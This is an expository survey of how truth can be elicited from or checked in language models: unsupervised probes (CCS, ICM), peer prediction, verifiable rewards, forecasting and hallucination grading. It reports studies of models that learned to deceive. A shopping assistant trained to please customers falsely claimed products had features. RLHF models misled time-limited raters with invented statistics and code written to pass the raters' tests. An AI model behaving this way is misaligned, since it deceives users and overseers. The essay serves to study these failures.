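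Shared errors limit the benefit of taking the majority answer, even when the average source is fairly good. Suppose each of 101 sources is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which concern popular misconceptions. Their average accuracy is still 60%. The majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong about the misconceptions, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Adding more sources of the same kind wouldn't raise that figure. If all 101 had copied their answers from a single source, the majority would be exactly as accurate as that source.

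### Are a model's words about anything?

All of this assumes that a model's sentences are about something in the world. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols in a computer program could have any meaning of their own. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Scholars can decipher a lost language because they already know another language and something about the world. Harnad proposed connecting basic words to sensory input. A system would learn which visible features distinguish horses from similar animals, attach the word "horse" to those features, and then use such words to define others.

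Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, and argue that text alone contains too little information for a model to learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but fails when the other islander asks about a newly invented coconut catapult or needs help fighting off a bear with some sticks. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

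*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that later models often answer such questions sensibly. The prediction that a system trained on text would fail these tests therefore now looks wrong, although a language model has read about many bears and catapults, while the octopus overheard only two people. Sensible answers don't settle whether those answers have meaning of their own. Bender and Koller also allow that some data contain more than text alone, such as computer code with tests that state the correct output, so their argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to models after post-training.

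Other philosophers reply that a word's history can connect it to the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trails happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trails aren't about anyone. A student called Luke then texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article containing nothing else. Gödel proved this, so Luke knows nothing true and substantial about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself. A model trained on the same article might inherit the same connection.

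The dispute then depends on whether a model can belong to the community that passes a name along. Saul Kripke, who developed this theory of names, thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the person it already names, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts. Whether a model intends anything is debatable. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) avoids this difficulty by arguing that a model's words can have derivative meaning, as photocopied words do, because they are causally connected to the original text. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly defends a limited form of reference that depends on human language.

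Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting words to images, as Harnad proposed, links one representation to another and leaves open how either represents the world. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or training selected it for doing so. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said and written. In language models, the clearest source of this selection is post-training that rewards factual accuracy. In a later post about the paper, they suggest more tentatively that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a network trained to predict the moves of a board game develops an internal record of the board.

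Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that evolution selected animals for feeding and escaping, whereas human raters select a model's answers. The model's connection to the world therefore comes from the raters. This matters for truth as well as meaning, because a rater who believes a myth may reward the model for repeating it.

Even if these replies succeed, they don't solve the problem of the three websites. Luke's false sentence and its true denial are both about Peano, so knowing what they are about doesn't show which one to believe.

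### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for its truth. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, a bullshitter only wants to make an impression. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to chatbots. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads people about what the speaker is trying to do.

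Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts the charge that chatbots bullshit. If a friend always understates how much he slept, you can infer that he slept longer than he says, but you learn nothing if he names a number without knowing or caring how long he slept. Landes therefore recommends using chatbots only for things you can check yourself, such as whether code works.

The model of unreliable sources makes the contrast between the liar and the bullshitter precise. The best way to combine independent answers, when the accuracies are known, is to give each source a weight of

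$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2. One that is right 10% of the time gets −2.2 and is just as useful once you know to reverse its answers. A source that is right half the time gets zero. But a source that is indifferent to the truth need not be right only half the time. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, and people still learn the temperature from it. Whether a chatbot's answer is evidence depends on how often such answers are right, which has to be tested.

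*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes models' indifference to truth to post-training, arguing that human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, so that "truth carries no gradient". This overstates the case. According to Munn and colleagues, OpenAI told the 40 people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to look for truthfulness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. Their ratings would have pushed the model towards the truth whenever the raters recognized it.

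A reward based only on satisfaction can make a model indifferent to truth, as critics fear. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this indifference by comparing what a model claims with the probability it gives to the same claim in a multiple-choice question, which they take as its belief. If the two are unrelated, the model counts as indifferent. A consistent liar doesn't, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

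Researchers tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training them to satisfy customers immediately. When Llama 3 8B could see that a cheap product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the facts it saw and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

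Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's tendency to report the truth had weakened more than its ability to identify it. Their evidence is limited because the multiple-choice answers are themselves outputs and may not reveal everything the model represents. But the original model's claims depended substantially on the facts, so the indifference to the truth came largely from what the later training rewarded.

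## Can agreement among a model's own judgements identify the truth?

If two of a model's judgments contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Several research groups have tried to use this fact to extract the knowledge stored in a language model without supplying any correct answers. They call this unsupervised elicitation, and it would be most useful on questions that people can't answer reliably, because nobody could label the examples that an ordinary probe needs. But a false story can also be consistent, which is an old objection to the coherence theory of truth.

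### A statement and its opposite

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. To remove the obvious difference between the two endings, it subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for each question is

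$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

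Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In one model, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still right 83.8% of the time. The activations evidently still contained information that the answers no longer reflected.

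The loss doesn't determine which answers are true, because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ on every question leaves it unchanged. The three websites had the same reversal symmetry. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better one, which requires knowing the right answers. They note that conjunctions could, in principle, identify the true answers. If the probe puts two claims in opposite groups, joining them with "and" produces a false claim, so the group it puts the joined claim in is the false one.

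### Why the probe may find something else

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the formula as well as truth does. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions that contain the letter "z" and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a consistency term of $(h - h)^2 = 0$. One of its two probabilities is always zero, so the confidence term is zero as well. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, even though its output depends only on whether the question contains a "z".

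The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favor truth if truth is prominent in the activations. To test this, the researchers ran movie reviews through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used CCS to identify the positive ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead.

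In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and the probes' answers mostly matched her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her word was the same as the word at the end of the prompt. That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment, where the example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

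The consistency requirement may not contribute much. A simpler method, which looks for the direction along which the paired activations differ most, was about 97% as accurate as CCS in the original experiments. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have similar problems, because Alice's beliefs are consistent too. A model that predicts web text benefits from representing what many groups believe, and each group rejects the opposite of what it believes.

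### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that the labels should also follow from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a base model's output probabilities and looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the program puts all the other labeled claims in the prompt and records the log probability the model gives to that claim's label, then adds up the results. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50.

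The researchers illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The sum for $I(D)$ counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

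| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $\alpha P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third set is free of contradictions but follows no single idea of harmlessness, so each label is hard to predict from the others. The second set reverses the ordinary idea of harmlessness, and it scores worse than the first only because the model has learned what "harmless" means. The last set is absurd, but it scores highest because a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same.

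For this reason, the search repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty alone. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. Suppose it starts on these four claims by marking claim 1 true. It then picks claim 2, and the model, copying the pattern, marks that true too. The two contradict each other, so the program compares "true, false" with "false, true" and keeps the pair with the higher score, which corrects the bad start. The search keeps any change that raises the total score, and sometimes one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

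*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes mutual predictability as an easily computed substitute for the joint probability of all the labels. The substitute can lose information. Suppose two labels must match, and the model gives a 90% probability to both being true and 10% to both being false. Each label can be predicted with certainty from the other, so both assignments get a perfect score for mutual predictability, even though the model considers the first nine times as likely.

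### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted Llama 3.1 base models with the labels from ICM and compared the results with those from correct labels. The CCS figures come from its best layer and the better of its two directions, so they overstate its performance.

| Task | With correct labels | With ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
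| Judging answers about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that exceeded theirs.

The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used it in reinforcement learning to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the grading, so the comparison measured how well the assistant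 met Anthropic's existing standard without testing whether that standard was right.

On a task designed to defeat ICM, its labels were no more accurate than guessing. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which was better. The model could certainly identify the poems that mentioned the sun, but nothing connected mentioning the sun with being better.

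A follow-up, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, suggests that these benchmarks were fairly easy. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and giving it many correct examples. The examples presumably show the model what the task is, even when the labels are wrong. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, closed 83% to 100% of the gap when combined with removing contradictions. Increasing the training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points when the labels were correct, but mostly didn't help the unsupervised methods tested.

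Shrivastava and colleagues also found that information about the right answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule grouped answers by their true labels, so four false answers to a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city had to be labelled all true or all false. A model that could reject one of them would therefore get the other three right without having to judge them. They couldn't reproduce ICM's results on two datasets with the published code. On one, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. ICM's near-match with correct labels on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

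### Three harder conditions

The standard tests are unusually convenient. They contain about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has an answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than truth does. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these features. They tested CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, but left out methods that fine-tune the model and ICM itself, which takes a lot of compute.

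The first test added a feature more noticeable than truth. Each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted statements from a political fact-checking site by whether they were left-wing or right-wing, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were factually correct.

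*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately to fix this problem in CCS. Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference to the results with the professor.

On the mathematics problems, CCS did at least as well when it trained only on wrong solutions as on a balanced set, but training only on correct solutions hurt it. Unbalanced data should be a problem in both cases because of the step that subtracts averages. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". It is unclear why the two cases differ.

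The results were worse on a task closer to real safety work, spotting sequences of computer commands that download and run malicious software. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model.

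The last dataset mixed mathematics with political claims about what the law ought to be. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong sums and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for the mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. If the political scores were spread exactly like the mathematical ones, $R$ would be 50%. If they had the same average but a tenth of the variance, it would be 91%. Every method that worked without correct labels for this task stayed below 60%. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, as the researchers report in a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

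Two remedies helped in some cases. One combined many probes, in the hope that some would track truth, and the other added labeled examples from an easier task. Some combinations of probes tracked factual correctness on the political statements, but they didn't solve a similar problem with online comments, where probes picked up toxicity instead of sexual explicitness. Without correct labels, a user couldn't tell which remedy had worked.

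### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Economists have a related way to get honest answers to questions that nobody can check. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

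An answer's score is the logarithm of the share of people who give it divided by the geometric mean of the shares people predict for it. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 70% of people say that we use only a tenth of our brains and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 30% reject this myth but expect 80% of people to believe it. The average prediction is then about 87% for the myth and 12% for its denial. The myth scores ln(0.70/0.87) = −0.22, and the denial scores ln(0.30/0.12), or about 0.9. A minority's answer can therefore score higher than the majority's if the minority knows what the majority thinks.

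Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser removed the second question in their peer-prediction method of 2005. It scores a report by how much it helps to predict somebody else's report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this for language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and a second, the target, answers it too. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source earns

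$$S = \log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's. If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's from 1% to 4%, it earns ln 4, or 1.39. The participants take turns as source and target, while the expert is always a separate model.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. A weak expert can be an advantage because it can't work out the answer alone and depends more on the source. A misleading source therefore harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

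The method's resistance to deception depends on several assumptions. The basic proof requires all the models to share the same prior expectations about one another's answers. A second proof allows these expectations to differ but requires many participants and experts from the same population, with limited disagreement among them. Both proofs show that one model gains nothing, or almost nothing, by deceiving while the others are honest, so they don't cover collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. Using a much smaller expert mostly prevented this.

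Honesty here also means reporting the model's private conclusion, which may be wrong. The score has the same reversal symmetry as CCS, since it wouldn't change if every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected them to.

The results by subject fit this limit. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions are most likely to be found in general knowledge, though Qiu and colleagues suggest only that models disagree less in their expectations about science.

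### What selects the right concept

All these methods depend on a concept that the model already has. Consistency rules out sets of labels that follow no concept, but a consistent set could follow truth, political leaning or Alice's opinion. The prompt can help select one of these, as the word "harmless" did in the example with four claims. This works when the model strongly connects the word with the intended concept and nothing else in the data is more prominent. Prompting failed on the political statements even though the prompt plainly specified factual correctness.

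The other way to select a concept is to use some correct answers, and several of these studies do so without emphasising it. Burns and colleagues used them to decide which direction of the probe meant "true". Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether the model has understood a written principle as intended.

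A few anchors may be enough for this, but they must include claims on which popular opinion is wrong, such as the claim that we use only a tenth of our brains. Tests of truth probes must include such claims too.

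## What can outside checks and human judgement add?

If a model's judgments could be equally consistent whether they follow truth, political leaning or one expert's opinion, somebody has to supply correct answers from outside. The table lists the ways developers get these answers, ordered by how directly logic or the world, rather than somebody's opinion, settles the answer.

| Source of the answer | What settles it | How it can go wrong |
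|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | The formal statement may differ from the intended theorem |
| Program tests | What the program does when it runs | The tests cover only some inputs |
| Measurement | An instrument | Readings cost time and money, and instruments can be faulty |
| Forecast that later resolves | What happens | A bad forecast can be lucky |
| Expert judgment | A trained person with enough time | Experts can share a mistake |
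| Ordinary rating | A quick impression | A convincing error can win |

### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can check. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning, and two of them end in 408. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the network to make every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

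The objective given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the reference answer. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all eight answers are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the rarity of success as the main difficulty with this method, whereas the main difficulty with human ratings is noise.

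The reward depends only on whether the output passes the check. A model that reaches the correct answer, 408, through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that multiplies correctly. A program that fails on long lists still passes if the tests use only short lists.

Proof checkers come closest to removing this problem because they examine every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

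Lean determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement. However, Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass.

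The more likely problem is that the code correctly proves a different theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Xena gives no reason to expect errors in the rest.

Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked those for the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof passes, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of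 published research, also warns that a person has to check whether each formal statement matches its source.

### Forecasts that come true or don't

No program can check most statements about the world, but time settles some of them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this to train Qwen3-32B, an open model. They froze a collection of news articles at a certain date and generated a yes-or-no question about a later event. The model read only articles from before that date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability $p$. A separate model then read later news to establish whether the event had happened ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$), and the forecast earned the log score:

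$$R = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

You maximize your expected score by reporting the probability you actually hold. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, while 90% scores −0.76 and 99% scores −1.39. All the events took place after the model's pretraining data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes.

The researchers tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before this training, its average score was −0.721, slightly worse than the −0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Training on 5,120 questions raised the score to −0.574. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often the events happened, fell from 21.8 to 10.4 percentage points. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training scored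 −0.683.

Because a single outcome is partly luck, small details of the training method matter. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasters on outcomes, cites a finding that a common step, dividing each forecast's advantage over its group by the group's standard deviation, can make models overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 85% and 95%. The 95% forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't, and on average the two effects nearly cancel. After the division, a small gain counts as much as a large loss. Since the 95% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues subtract the group's average but leave out the division.

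More recent systems also learn to gather evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search for information published before each question's cutoff. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. Its error score was slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256), but the difference is too small on 265 questions to show that it forecasts better. It cost about a twentieth as much to run. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead generates about 2,000 new questions a day and trains models as the outcomes arrive.

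Forecasts have an advantage over most other sources of correct answers because nobody can copy the answer beforehand. But the outcome usually still reaches the training program as text. *Future-as-Label* used a language model to determine what had happened from news reports, and dropped events the model couldn't resolve with high confidence. News also covers some subjects better than others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that reports of scientific breakthroughs can appear late, which makes the "future" event easier to guess. The same paper found that better calibration carried over to tests unlike the training questions. That is encouraging, but a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about a particular myth, and some questions, such as how much of our brains we use, won't be settled by an upcoming event.

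### When "I don't know" is the best answer

A forecaster can earn a good score by honestly reporting 60% confidence, but most tests of language models give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

Part of the problem begins in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues relate how often a model produces false statements to how well it recognizes true ones. Their test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that when plausible errors far outnumber right answers, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. For example, a stranger's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so if the birthday was missing from the training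 text, the model can only guess on the test and will be wrong half the time. Twice that error rate is 100%, so nearly every birthday it states for such people will be false.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from a text by counting those that appear exactly once. A naturalist who has caught many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that patterns that recur throughout the text, such as grammar, don't cause these errors.

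The proof assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. If a model gave its likelier statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss. A system that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual grading discourages it. A right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way.

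They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer held at 60% then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is +0.6. The table shows how the threshold changes the best choice for the answer held at 60%.

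| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Rewards from automatic checks can have the same flaw as the benchmarks. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematical problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement training could reduce how often models declined to answer them by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models largely went back to declining and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

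A penalty for errors works only if the answer key is right. If the key contains a popular myth, a model loses three points for confidently rejecting it.

### From checkable questions to open ones

Much of what people ask has no answer key, so it matters whether training on checkable questions helps a model answer the rest. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several versions of a base model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 prompts. Some versions learned from a check against a reference answer, and others from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole reply without seeing a reference answer.

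| Training prompts and reward | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
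| Ordinary chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on checked mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat did. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, since a model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. By contrast, training with the reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training with the checker did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model of human preferences may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like.

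These results provide little evidence about whether a model's answers to open questions are true. The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the reply, and a pleasant, well-organized reply can win while being wrong. The experiment did not measure whether practice on checkable problems makes a model more accurate about history or nutrition.

Another approach is to extend the checks to subjects where answers seldom have a fixed form. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains from applying verifiable rewards to medicine, psychology, economics and other such subjects. But a simple rule can't determine whether two differently worded medical answers agree. In their training on many subjects, Yin and colleagues used a small language model to make that comparison, so the check itself depended partly on a model's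 judgment.

### Raters reward what convinces them

For open questions, developers mostly rely on ratings, but a rater can reward only what looks correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such ratings. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, while raters had three minutes. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one.

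The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers.

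| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model built from similar arguments, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't being lazy.

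The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics, picked out helpful fragments of the passage and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the raters' tests, which it had never seen. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. A probe that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on the models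 trained on apparent correctness.

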